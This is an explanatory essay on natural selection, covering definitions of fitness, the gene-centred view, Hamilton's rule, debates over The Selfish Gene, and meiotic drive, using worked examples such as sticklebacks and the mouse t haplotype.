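# Gene-level and organism-level fitness, and why evolution does not optimise for the species or for civilisation

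## What is fitness, and what can have it?

Natural selection is the process by which some inherited variants become more common in a population, and others rarer, because of their effects on survival and reproduction. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and Darwin argued for it at length the next year in *On the Origin of Species*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* repeats one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves vary in leg length. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and are less likely to starve, so they leave more cubs, which tend to have long legs too. Over many generations, long legs spread from a few animals through the population.

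Biologists use "fitness" to mean what natural selection favours, but the term has no single definition. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) review many candidates, including the number of offspring per generation, the growth rate per unit of time, and the probability that a new mutation takes over a population. They recommend describing short-run selection through the births, deaths and growth of organisms, and long-run selection through genetic lineages, each consisting of all the gene copies that descend from one mutation. Organisms and genes can therefore both have fitness, but in different senses, and much confusion about whom evolution benefits comes from mixing up the two.

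### The three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: variation (individuals in a population differ), differences in reproduction (some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others), and inheritance (parents' success in contributing to later generations correlates with that of their offspring). The population will change as long as all three hold.

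The list leaves out much that people associate with Darwin. It specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance could be genetic or cultural. It does not require scarcity either. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in a flask with more nutrient broth than they can use. Suppose the strains start in equal numbers, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After an hour, each cell of the first strain has become eight and each cell of the second has become four. The first strain has grown from half of the bacteria to two thirds, although no cell took food from any other.

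Anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences can meet these conditions, whether or not it is an organism. Lewontin went through the candidates in order of size, starting with molecules. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed a copying enzyme with the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copies accumulated, some with errors, and the variants that were copied faster took over the mixture. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the substance was present. Cells inside a body can also meet the conditions. A tumour is a line of cells that outgrows its neighbours, and chemotherapy works by lowering the relative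 fitness of cells that divide. On a larger scale, one population may come to make up a greater share of its species, and the same reasoning extends to whole species.

A group or a species can meet the conditions for selection, but this does not show how strong selection at that level is in practice. Lewontin acknowledged in 1970 that there were many theories of selection on units other than the individual but almost no direct evidence for them.

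*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) points out that fitness need not be heritable, so long as the trait that affects it is. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's reproduction from then on. Lewontin's later versions of the conditions reflect this by requiring only that offspring resemble their parents.

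Timing is a harder case for Godfrey-Smith. Type A splits into two after one day, and type B splits into two after two days. Individuals of both types leave two offspring, so counting offspring doesn't distinguish them. But A multiplies by 2 each day and B by the square root of 2, about 1.41, so A takes over. Counting offspring is strictly accurate only where generations are synchronised, as in annual plants and many insects. For humans and most other organisms it is a simplification, though usually a good enough one.

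### Genes, alleles and two kinds of fitness

The word "gene" has two meanings. In the older sense, which goes back to Gregor Mendel's work on peas, a gene is a unit of heredity, something parents pass on that makes a difference to their offspring. In the molecular sense, it is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a working RNA molecule. An allele is one version of a gene at a given place in the genome. For example, most mammals stop producing lactase, the protein that breaks down milk sugar, after childhood, but some people carry an allele that keeps production going in adults. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* reports that this allele is absent from Central European remains more than 5,000 years old and now has a frequency above 70% in many European populations.

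Organism-level fitness is an organism's expected number of surviving offspring. A broader measure, inclusive fitness, adds the organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Defining fitness by actual offspring would invite an old objection, that "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition and so explains nothing. Most philosophers of biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, answer that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A well-equipped animal can die without offspring through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break.

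Bad luck often eliminates beneficial mutations. Smith and colleagues cite a classic result by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane that, in a population of constant size, a new mutation that raises expected offspring by a small fraction *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of establishing itself. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98 times in 100. Fitness also depends on variation around the expected number of offspring. A type that leaves two offspring every year and a type that alternates between one and three both average two, but over two years the first multiplies by four and the second by three.

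Gene-level fitness is the rate at which an allele's share grows relative to rival alleles at the same place in the genome. An allele survives and breeds only through the bodies that carry it, so its success is an average over all of them, and that average can be quite different from the success of any one kind of body.

An experiment with sticklebacks, small fish that live in both the sea and fresh water, shows the difference. Most sea sticklebacks have armour plates, but populations that move into lakes have repeatedly lost them. Every fish has two copies of a gene that affects plating. Researchers bred fish carrying two alleles of this gene, C for complete plating and L for low plating, and released the offspring into four freshwater ponds. In the LibreTexts figures, fish with two C copies fell from 55% of the juveniles to 21% of the adults. Fish with one copy of each allele rose from 23%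 to 53%, and fish with two L copies rose slightly, from 22% to 26%.

On survival, which is one component of fitness, the mixed fish did by far the best. But a mixed fish cannot pass on its combination of alleles, because each egg or sperm receives either C or L. L rose from 33.5% of all copies among the juveniles to 52.5% among the adults, at the expense of C, and that change does carry over to the next generation. The terms "replicator" and "vehicle" reflect this difference. The survey article *Selfish genetic elements* applies "replicator" to genes, which make faithful copies of themselves, and "vehicle" to organisms, which interact with the environment.

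### Gene copies and DNA molecules

An allele's share is different from the number of DNA molecules that carry it, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay against a popular analogy between evolution and AI training, illustrates the difference. Making DNA takes very few of an animal's resources, so if selection favoured the number of DNA molecules, animals that packed several spare genomes into every cell should have a huge advantage. Organisms generally don't do this, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei, including the DNA.

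A parent puts one copy of each gene into an egg or sperm, however many copies its liver cells hold. Spare genomes in the liver therefore produce no additional young, and they die with the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) gives the example of a chicken, where the DNA in its egg may have an indefinitely long line of descendants, while the DNA in its wing is a dead end. Building the spare genomes would also use material and energy, so they would likely reduce fitness slightly.

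Some stretches of DNA are exceptions because they insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. When this happens in the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, the young inherit the extra copies. Like other copies, these matter because they can reach later generations. Smith and colleagues suggest keeping gene-level accounts of births and deaths for such cases. In these accounts, a gene gains copies when organisms reproduce or when it is duplicated within a genome, and it loses copies when organisms die or when copies are deleted.

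### Relative and absolute fitness

Absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring. Relative fitness is that number compared with those of rivals in the same population, and selection depends only on relative fitness.

Take a population with 100 organisms of each of two types, which reproduce without sex and die after breeding. Organisms of the first type leave 0.9 surviving offspring each on average, and those of the second type leave 0.8. In the next generation there are 90 of the first and 80 of the second. The first type has risen from 50% of the population to about 53%, and the population has shrunk from 200 to 170. If the two rates stay the same, the sequence continues like this:

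| Generation | First type | Second type | Total | First type's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 170 | 53% |
| 2 | 81 | 64 | 145 | 56% |
| 10 | 35 | 11 | 46 | 76% |
| 20 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 91% |

The general rule is short. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of the two types and *W*₁ and *W*₂ their absolute fitnesses. The first type's share in the next generation is then

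*p*′ = *W*₁*p* / (*W*₁*p* + *W*₂*q*).

Here the first type's share after one generation is 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53%. If both fitnesses doubled, to 1.8 and 1.6, the population would grow from 200 to 340 in one generation, but the first type's share would be the same because the factor of two cancels. The shares alone therefore don't show whether a population is growing or shrinking.

Selection sometimes coincides with population growth. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a laboratory relative of HIV. Twelve weeks after infection, researchers gave the animal an antiviral drug, and the amount of virus in its blood began to fall, which suggests that the original strain's absolute fitness had dropped below one. Then a resistant mutant arose, going from undetectable in week 13 to the entire virus population by week 20, and the amount of virus climbed back. The virus recovered because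 the resistant strain happened to have an absolute fitness above one. If that strain had merely declined more slowly than the original, it would still have taken over, but the virus population would have kept shrinking.

The difference between relative and absolute fitness matters in conservation. *Seeing the forest for the trees*, which tests a method for predicting from genetic data how populations will fare as the climate changes, warns that shifts in allele frequency reflect only relative fitness. A genotype can spread through a population that is heading for extinction. Smith and colleagues note that many standard models cannot represent this problem, because they treat population size as a fixed input, however poorly every type survives and reproduces.

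### Adaptation and the language of purpose

An adaptation is a trait that exists because selection favoured it for a particular effect. Hearts pump blood, and animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, so the heart is an adaptation for pumping. Hearts also make a thumping noise that helps doctors with diagnosis, but the noise is a by-product of pumping, and its use in diagnosis played no part in the heart's evolution. Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called such by-products "spandrels", which the biographical article *Richard Lewontin* defines as features that follow necessarily from other features without directly improving fitness. A trait's present usefulness therefore does not establish that it is an adaptation, because that is a claim about its history.

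When the faster deer in a herd escape predators and leave more young, the herd's average speed goes up. Speed is an adaptation of the deer, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the herd, because selection acted on differences between individual deer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general form of this mistake, in which people find selection acting on some kind of entity and conclude that the entity has adaptations of its own, as the most common error in the debate over levels of selection. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, an article on natural purpose, makes a related distinction. Selection proceeds by changing gene frequencies, but the traits that look purposeful belong to whole organisms and, in special cases, to tightly integrated groups.

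Because adaptations look purposeful, biologists often write as though genes "try" to spread or evolution "wants" offspring. Ågren and Patten (2022) review the long dispute over this habit in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*. The zoologist Richard Dawkins, who did most to popularise it, explained that "Genes are trying to increase their numbers" means that the genes whose effects we see around us tend to be those that behaved in ways that increased their numbers. The geneticist Brian Charlesworth objected, in a review of a book on genetic conflict, that "Genes or genetic elements do not 'want' anything". Godfrey-Smith grants that such language helps people find hypotheses but calls it a trap, because it misleads them on foundational questions and is hard to stop using once they start. Ågren and Patten would allow it for generating ideas, provided the ideas are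 then checked against an explicit model of gene frequencies.

That test is sensible, and "evolution wants the species to survive" fails it. In the table above, selection raises the first type's share in every generation while the population shrinks towards zero. The formula uses present shares and present fitnesses and has no term for how many organisms will be alive later, so a variant that would rescue the population fifty generations from now gains no advantage from that today. "Evolution wants" is shorthand for a process without foresight, and it is safe to use only where the longer statement about shares is also true.

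These definitions leave three questions open. The first is whether selection raises the fitness of genes, organisms, or something larger, such as groups or species. The second is why organisms exist at all, if alleles are what lasts and every allele competes with others. The third is whether fitness predicts what an agent wants, given that selection acted on what its ancestors did, whatever their reasons.

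## Why say that selection favours genes rather than organisms?

The gene-centred view treats adaptive evolution as competition among alleles, with organisms as the means of passing them on. The English biologist W. D. Hamilton used it in 1963 and 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. The American biologist George Williams made the general case in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Dawkins popularised the view in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and refined it in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). Few people outside biology have heard of Williams, although, as Edge notes, he put the gene at the centre of selection before Dawkins did.

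Williams and Dawkins wanted above all to explain adaptations, and they thought this meant finding out what an adaptation is good for. Ågren (2023), in *Genes and organisms in the legacy of the modern synthesis*, calls this the beneficiary question, a name he takes from the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd. The question is what ultimately benefits from natural selection. A hawk's eye helps the hawk, but the hawk will be dead in a few years, and selection needs a vast number of generations to produce an eye. Williams was looking for something that lasts long enough to benefit from the whole process.

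### What lasts from one generation to the next

Williams used Socrates as an example. Socrates may have had many children, but his death from hemlock destroyed both his body and his genotype, meaning his full combination of alleles. His children could not inherit that genotype whole. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, passes on only one copy of each gene, and recombination shuffles the copies that came from the two parents. A child of Socrates therefore had half of his genes, a grandchild had about a quarter, and a descendant ten generations later had about one in a thousand. In Williams's words, "meiosis and recombination destroy genotypes as surely as death". A single allele, however, normally arrived intact in any descendant who inherited it. Dawkins, in *Foxes in the Show*, calls this reasoning "clear and irrefutable".

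A year before Williams's book, the population geneticists James Crow and Motoo Kimura made a related point in *Evolution in Sexual and Asexual Populations* (1965). They argued that recombination breaks up gene combinations as effectively as it makes them, in reply to biologists who often praised sex for the enormous number of combinations it can produce. In an asexual population, selection can use all the genetic differences between organisms, including those that depend on a particular combination. With free recombination, it can use only the part that comes from adding up the average effects of single alleles. If two alleles are excellent together and useless apart, a parent with one copy of each does well but passes both to only about a quarter of its young.

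The argument depends on an unusual definition of "gene". Dawkins defines a gene as any stretch of chromosome that could last enough generations to serve as a unit of selection, whatever its length and whatever it codes for. Ågren points out that this definition makes one gene of the whole genome of the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, because recombination does not normally break it up. The same is true of the entire genome of a strictly clonal organism. Williams's argument against genotypes is therefore an argument about sexual species.

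Dawkins used the word "replicators" for the things that last. A good replicator makes many accurate copies, and those copies persist for a long time. Organisms don't copy themselves accurately. If a lizard loses a toe, its young still have all their toes, whereas a change in a gene in the lizard's eggs will appear in every later copy of that gene. Organisms are vehicles rather than replicators, but one object can be both. The RNA molecules in Spiegelman's experiment were copied directly and competed directly, so they were replicators and their own vehicles.

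### Hamilton's rule

The gene-centred view proved its worth on the question of why animals help each other, which had troubled biologists since Darwin. The Freethinker's 2026 review of *The Selfish Gene* illustrates the problem with meerkats, small African mammals that take turns watching for predators while the others feed. A mutant that never stood guard would still hear the alarm calls but avoid the risk of guard duty. It should leave more young than its companions that stand guard, and guard duty should disappear.

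Hamilton answered by counting copies of the allele for helping, whichever bodies they are in. Suppose a rare allele causes its carriers to help a relative. Each act of help reduces the carrier's number of surviving offspring by *c* and increases the relative's by *b*. Let *r*, the relatedness, be the probability that the relative has inherited the same allele from a shared ancestor. Because the allele is rare, a carrier almost always has one copy of it and one of the ordinary allele, so each of the carrier's offspring has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it.

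The helper has *c* fewer offspring, which costs the allele *c*/2 copies. The relative has *b* more offspring. The relative carries the allele with probability *r*, and in that case half of the extra offspring inherit it, so the allele gains *rb*/2 copies. The allele spreads if the gain exceeds the loss. The halves cancel, which leaves Hamilton's rule:

*rb* > *c*.

For full siblings *r* is 1/2, because the parent that gave the allele to one of them had an even chance of giving it to the other. If the helper has one fewer offspring as a result of helping and the sibling has three more, then *rb* is 1.5, which is more than the 1 lost, and the allele spreads. For half-siblings *r* is 1/4, so *rb* is 0.75, which is too low for the allele to spread. The table shows the number of copies of the allele over 100 such acts.

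| Who receives the help | *r* | Copies lost | Copies gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full siblings | 1/2 | 50 | 75 | +25 |
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | 50 | 37.5 | −12.5 |
| First cousins | 1/8 | 50 | 18.75 | −31.25 |

In all three rows, the helpers have 100 fewer offspring and the recipients have 300 more. Helping half-siblings or cousins therefore adds 200 animals to the population, but selection still removes the allele that causes it.

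Haldane is supposed to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Those numbers are exactly the break-even points for his genes, so selection would favour the sacrifice only if it saved at least three brothers or nine cousins.

The count above assumed a rare allele, but the rule also holds for common ones. To keep the algebra short, suppose that each organism has only one copy of the gene, and let *p* be the helping allele's share of the population. A relative's copy matches the helper's through shared ancestry with probability *r*. Otherwise it is in effect a random draw from the population, and it is the helping allele with probability *p*. The *b* extra offspring therefore carry the helping allele at a rate of *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*. Each act changes the number of helping alleles by *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − *c*, and it changes the number of all alleles at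 that place in the genome by *b* − *c*. The helping allele's share rises if the first number is greater than *p* times the second. The difference between them simplifies to

(1 − *p*)(*rb* − *c*),

which is positive exactly when *rb* > *c*.

Selection does not favour helping everyone, even though any two people share nearly all of their DNA sequence. Help given to random members of the population benefits the helping allele and its rivals in proportion to their present shares, so those shares do not change. Only a better-than-random chance that the recipient carries the allele can offset the helper's loss of fitness, and relatedness, *r*, measures that excess.

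The rule's derivation assumes that costs and benefits simply add up, and *b* and *c* must count only the offspring that survive competition with one another. If a sister's extra young crowd out the helper's own, the real benefit is smaller than it looks. The derivation doesn't require an animal to know who its relatives are or to calculate anything. An allele that makes a chick tolerate whatever shares its nest can satisfy the rule, because the other chicks in a nest are usually siblings.

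### The organism as the actor

Counting copies of an allele is awkward for someone watching birds, who cannot see their alleles. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, therefore restated the result as a property of individuals, which he named inclusive fitness. It is the organism's own reproduction, excluding any due to help from others, plus the effects of its behaviour on relatives' reproduction, each multiplied by *r*.

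An animal might have two offspring if it doesn't help a full sibling, but only one if it does. With that help, the sibling has three more offspring than it would have had otherwise. The animal's inclusive fitness is 2 if it doesn't help and 1 + ½ × 3, or 2.5, if it does. The sum excludes the offspring that the sibling would have had without help. People often include them by mistake, which would give an animal credit just for having a large family.

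Because of this restriction, the organism's own behaviour causes everything that inclusive fitness counts, and in that sense the organism controls it. Ågren contrasts this with neighbour-modulated fitness, which counts all of an organism's own offspring, including those it has only because others helped it. An organism does not control how much help it receives. Inclusive fitness leaves out the effects of that help, so a biologist can treat the organism as an actor and ask which behaviour would make the sum largest. Hamilton concluded that each organism should appear "to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness", but how closely real organisms fit that description is a separate question.

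Some of Hamilton's admirers thought he should have explained selection in terms of genes alone, without introducing inclusive fitness as a measure for organisms. Dawkins called inclusive fitness a "last-ditch rescue attempt" on behalf of the individual organism, and John Maynard Smith called it an "absolute swine to calculate". Dawkins defined it as the quantity an organism will appear to maximise when gene survival is what is really being maximised, and he said Hamilton approved this definition. Gene-level and inclusive-fitness calculations usually give the same answer, and biologists use whichever is easier for the problem.

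### What "selfish" means

The helping allele in the first row of the table spreads by making its carriers give up offspring for their siblings. In Dawkins's terms, it is a selfish gene that produces altruistic animals. "Selfish" means that the allele becomes more common by displacing its rivals, regardless of anyone's motives. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic in the biological sense because it harms itself and benefits its relatives, whatever it feels, if anything.

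Brown (2026), in *Not selfish — and not really genes*, finds a second meaning of "selfish" in Dawkins's book. In this sense, a gene is selfish if it has a distinct identity on which selection can act, which also implies nothing about psychology. Brown thinks a new word for this would have prevented much confusion, some of it Dawkins's own. The physiologist Denis Noble and his brother Raymond go further in *How the Central Dogma and the Theory of Selfish Genes Misled...* (2025), arguing that "selfish" is invalid literally and as a metaphor. They may be right that the word has done harm, but Hamilton's derivation does not contain it, and replacing it with "increasing in share" would not change the theory.

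### Selection acts on whole organisms

When a hawk kills a mouse, all the mouse's alleles die together, helpful and harmful alike. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr rejected the gene as the object of selection for this reason, calling the idea "totally non-Darwinian". Gould made the same complaint, that selection cannot "see" genes. The geneticist Sewall Wright, a founder of population genetics along with Fisher and Haldane, had already written in 1931 that selection relates to the organism as a whole and its environment. *A strategy to what end?*, an article on the history of population biology, quotes a careful version from the botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins. He said that the external environment can act only on individual organisms, through their survival, death or rate of reproduction, but that evolution has to be measured by changes in the gene pool, the population's whole stock of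 alleles.

Dawkins could accept Stebbins's statement. His distinction between vehicles and replicators makes much the same point, since a hawk kills or spares organisms and the next generation inherits their alleles. So the objection works against the claim that selection acts directly on genes and not on organisms. The Freethinker's review comes close to this claim when it denies that selection acts "even, in truth, at the level of individual organisms". Williams's argument shows that organisms don't last, but not that they play no part in selection.

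### Records and causes

The philosophers William Wimsatt and Elliott Sober developed a subtler objection in the early 1980s, Sober in an article with Lewontin. They argued that allele frequencies record the results of selection without causing them, as a shop's accounts record its sales, and that a biologist who explains evolution by allele fitnesses mistakes the record for the cause. Gould repeated the argument for a general audience.

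Their main example was the kind of case where organisms with two different alleles do best, as in the stickleback experiment. Compared with fish that had two C alleles, fish with one C and one L survived about six times as well, and fish with two Ls about three times as well. Averaged over all the fish, an L copy was about 2.2 times as likely to survive as a C copy. If the same survival rates applied in a population where L already made up 90% of copies and the fish had mated at random, nine out of ten C copies would be in fish with one of each allele, which survive best, and nine out of ten L copies would be in fish with two Ls. A C copy would then be about 1.6 times as likely to survive as an L copy, and C would spread.

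The three kinds of fish have the same fitness in both cases, but the allele with the advantage in one case is at a disadvantage in the other. Sober and Lewontin concluded that the real causes are the properties of whole genotypes, and that allele fitness is an artefact of averaging.

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied in 1988 that an allele's effects always depend on its surroundings, which include the other allele in the same body. Ågren traces this idea to a 1918 paper in which Fisher separated genetic from environmental causes of variation. For a single allele, the rest of the genome became part of the environment, along with rainfall and temperature. Fur colour affects a mouse's survival even though dark fur helps on dark rock and does harm on sand. In the same way, an L allele can help next to a C and do harm next to another L.

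This reply shows that alleles are causes. L changes a fish's armour, the armour affects survival, and survival changes L's share. But Sober and Lewontin were right that the average doesn't show how the change comes about. Someone who knew only that L copies had survived 2.2 times as well would predict that L would take over completely. A correct prediction requires knowing the survival of all three kinds of fish. Explanations in terms of whole organisms can also be incomplete, because some genes spread by getting into more than their expected share of a carrier's eggs or sperm, without benefiting the carrier.

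### Other genes, development and other kinds of inheritance

Hardly any trait depends on a single gene. IAI TV's *Beyond The Selfish Gene* objects that most variations in single genes make no difference to reproduction on average, because gene networks compensate for them and a gene's effect depends on other genes. The essay proposes that the unit of evolution is instead the type of network. Noble, Noble and Bourret make a related criticism in *We've got biology wrong, and that's why the Human Genome Project failed*, arguing that biologists have treated genes as the controllers of the cell when they are its tools.

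Both criticisms are largely right about how bodies work, and they are very important in medicine. They weaken the theory of selection less, because the theory compares organisms that differ. *The Organism as a System*, which is critical of giving genes too much importance, explains that "a gene for blue eyes" means whatever parents transmit that reliably goes with blue rather than brown eyes in otherwise similar people. No single gene builds an eye. Similarly, a cook can recognise that a missing letter in a recipe spoiled a cake without believing that letters make cakes. For selection to change how common an allele is, the allele needs only some average effect on reproduction across the many bodies that carry it. Selection does not act on a variation with no average effect, and nobody on the gene-centred side claims otherwise.

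The Socrates objection also applies to the network proposal because, as the IAI TV essay acknowledges, sex reshuffles each individual's network. A type of network can therefore recur only if the alleles that produce it are common enough to keep ending up in the same individual. Dawkins's definition already counts alleles as one gene if they sit close together on a chromosome and are inherited together for many generations.

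The essay's second objection is that organisms inherit more than DNA sequences. Cells attach chemical marks to DNA that make genes more or less active, and some of these epigenetic marks pass from parent to offspring. The biologist Jerry Coyne, defending Dawkins in *Nathaniel Comfort’s misguided take on The Selish Gene at 50* (2026), argues that marked DNA can change a population only if it replicates faster than unmarked DNA, in which case the marked DNA is itself a successful replicator. He adds that almost no known evolutionary change has been based on marks that the DNA sequence does not itself specify.

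Coyne's first point is about logic. Dawkins defined replicators by what they do, so a mark that parents passed on accurately for thousands of generations would count as a replicator. Coyne's second point depends on evidence, so new findings could overturn it. If long-lasting marks turned out to be common, the argument for replicators would still hold, but "gene" would be the wrong name for many of them.

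### Facts and descriptions

Much of the dispute is about facts that biologists can find out, such as how long epigenetic marks last, how often genes spread at their carriers' expense, and how much genetic change is due to chance. Fisher and Wright disagreed about the last of these, and Ågren traces several later quarrels over the gene-centred view to them. He argues that the view descends from Fisher's version of evolutionary theory, which made adaptation central and gave chance a small role, even though Williams and Dawkins presented it as the standard theory.

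Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. If Mayr and Dawkins had each used the survival figures for the three kinds of stickleback to predict the next generation, they would have given the same number. They would still have disagreed about whether to call the fish or the allele the thing selected.

A standard formula shows how little separates the two descriptions. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* expresses natural selection as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, taken over all the individuals in a population:

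change due to selection = Cov(*g*, *v*).

Here *v* is an organism's fitness relative to the population average, and *g* is the heritable part of its trait. The units are organisms, but *g* is a weighted sum of the alleles each organism carries, so the same equation also shows which alleles selection favours.

This is the basis of the pluralist position, which holds that gene-level and organism-level accounts are both legitimate and that the choice depends on the problem. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes the gene's-eye view, a perspective biologists can take on nearly any case of selection, from selection among genes within one body, a process that happens only sometimes. Ågren regards the gene-centred view and inclusive fitness as equivalent in most situations. They are not equivalent when genes in the same body have different routes into the next generation, because then the organism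 has no single interest to maximise. *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* gives an example from Haig, an evolutionary biologist, in which a young animal's paternal alleles favour taking more from the mother than its maternal alleles do. In such cases, Ågren prefers to think of an organism as a compromise among its genes.

Ågren admits that most of his colleagues don't think this way. At a 2018 congress of evolutionary biologists in Montpellier, with about 2,700 participants, only six of the 78 symposia attracted fewer submissions than the one on genetic conflict. Most biologists study whole organisms and can safely ignore the conflicts inside them. This is one reason he rejects the complaint that the gene-centred view has made biology forget about organisms.

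### *The Selfish Gene* after fifty years

In June 2026, Oxford University Press published a fiftieth-anniversary edition of Dawkins's *Selfish Gene* (2026) with a new epilogue and appendix. The reviews selected by the publisher are favourable, as expected, but they include one by Ågren, who knows the criticisms well and wrote in *Science* that the book "remains essential reading". The philosopher Okasha reached a similar verdict. The announcement of his anniversary lecture, University of Bergen's *The Selfish Gene at 50* (2026), says that many of Dawkins's insights are "importantly correct" despite the criticisms and fifty years of new science. *Darwinizing Gaia* argues for selection on whole communities of species, a far larger unit than any Dawkins would accept, but still credits the gene's-eye view with meeting Darwin's aim of explaining complex adaptations by natural laws alone.

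Brown admires the book but considers the division between replicators and vehicles its most important mistake. He prefers the philosopher David Hull's term "interactor", because "vehicle" suggests that an organism is merely driven around. In his view, an organism's behaviour is independent and unpredictable, and it determines which genes get copied. Coyne disagrees and says that organisms are passive, because the behaviour by which they influence the spread of genes is itself a product of genes. Hamilton's rule does not depend on which of them is right, because it uses the values of *r*, *b* and *c*, which are the same whether an animal helps by instinct or has learned to.

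*The Selfish Gene at 50* (Tanghe, 2025), the most pointed of the recent reassessments, calls Dawkins's book both a milestone and a millstone. Tanghe argues that new theories usually develop beyond their first famous statement, but that Dawkins's version has stayed unusually influential, and that Dawkins advanced it for the wrong reason, as an argument against selection between groups. Tanghe has a strong case on the logic. If some groups flourish and others die out, the alleles common in the successful groups increase, so a gene-level account would cover selection between groups just as it covers selection between organisms. The fact that genes are the replicators therefore doesn't settle whether groups are ever vehicles.

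## How can a gene spread while harming its carrier?

An allele usually spreads because its carriers, or their relatives, leave more surviving offspring. A heterozygote, an organism with two different alleles of a gene, normally passes each allele to half of its offspring, so neither gains an advantage from inheritance itself. But if one allele gets into more than half of the offspring, it can become more common even though its carriers have fewer offspring than other organisms.

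Biologists call this meiotic drive, although the bias often arises after meiosis, when one kind of sperm disables another. They treated it as a curiosity for decades, but Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* that it is common and has shaped many genome features that benefit no organism.

### The t haplotype of house mice

The best-known example is the t haplotype, which geneticists discovered in house mice in 1927. A haplotype is a set of alleles on one chromosome that offspring inherit together. The t haplotype takes up about a third of chromosome 17. Several inversions (long reversed segments) prevent it from recombining with the ordinary version of the chromosome, so a mouse inherits the whole block or none of it. The block is therefore a single gene by Dawkins's definition, and it competes with the ordinary version as an allele.

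A male with one copy of each version makes equal numbers of t sperm and ordinary sperm. But before meiosis separates the two versions, genes in the t haplotype make products that reach all of the sperm. These products, called the poison, disturb a protein that controls the beating of the sperm's tail. The t haplotype also encodes an antidote, an altered form of the same protein, which partly restores swimming but stays inside the sperm that carry the t haplotype. The ordinary sperm therefore swim badly and seldom reach an egg. According to Presgraves and colleagues, 90–100% of such a male's offspring inherit the t haplotype. Female carriers pass it to half of their offspring.

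The harm appears in mice that inherit two copies. Most versions of the t haplotype include a mutation that is lethal unless the mouse also has an ordinary copy, so embryos with two copies of the same version die in the womb. Biologists know of at least 16 versions. Mice with two different versions can survive, but the males are sterile.

Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues measured the harm by breeding descendants of wild Swiss mice in the laboratory (*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, 2013). When two carriers mated, their litters were 40% smaller at birth. In a second set of crosses, the researchers used scars in the mothers' wombs to count the embryos that had implanted and then died, and these deaths accounted for the missing pups. The loss is close to what the rules of inheritance predict. If the mother passes the t haplotype to half of the embryos and the father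 passes it to 90%, then 45% of the embryos receive two copies.

### The condition for spread

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, analyse a simpler case than the mouse. In their model, drive works in both sexes and a single copy of the driving allele is enough to harm the carrier. Suppose that carriers lose a fraction *c* of their offspring, and that heterozygotes pass the allele to (1 + *t*)/2 of the rest. Here *t* measures the strength of drive and is unrelated to the name of the mouse haplotype. Inheritance is fair when *t* is 0, and every offspring inherits the allele when *t* is 1.

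In a population of constant size, organisms leave two surviving offspring each on average, because every offspring has two parents. A copy of an ordinary allele goes to half of them, so it leaves one copy in the next generation. While the driving allele is rare, almost all its carriers are heterozygotes. They leave 2(1 − *c*) offspring each and pass the allele to (1 + *t*)/2 of them. Each copy is therefore replaced by

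2(1 − *c*) × (1 + *t*)/2 = (1 − *c*)(1 + *t*)

copies, and the allele spreads when (1 − *c*)(1 + *t*) > 1.

If *t* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3, a carrier leaves 1.4 offspring instead of 2, and 90% of them inherit the allele, so the carrier passes on an average of 1.26 copies. The number of copies grows by 26% a generation even though carriers have 30% fewer offspring than non-carriers. With the strongest possible drive, *t* = 1, an allele could spread as long as it reduced its carriers' offspring by less than half.

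In this model, the driving allele keeps its advantage until no other allele is left, even as the damage mounts. One copy is enough to harm an organism, so when the driving allele is common, most ordinary alleles are in harmed organisms too. A heterozygote also passes the ordinary allele to only 10% of its young. The table uses Scott and West's equation with these values of *t* and *c* and a starting share of 1%.

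| Generation | Driving allele's share | Average offspring, compared with a population without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 98% |
| 10 | 11% | 94% |
| 15 | 37% | 82% |
| 20 | 96% | 70% |

Soon after generation 20 the allele reaches fixation, so every organism has two copies of it. Every organism now leaves 30% fewer offspring than its ancestors did, and the allele no longer has a transmission advantage, because there are no heterozygotes left in which it could be passed on more often than another allele. Selection would not restore the old allele even if a mutation recreated it. Its first carriers would be heterozygotes, which would have as few offspring as everyone else and pass the old allele to only a tenth of them, so it would soon disappear again. Recovery would need a different kind of mutation, such as one elsewhere in the genome that silences the drive.

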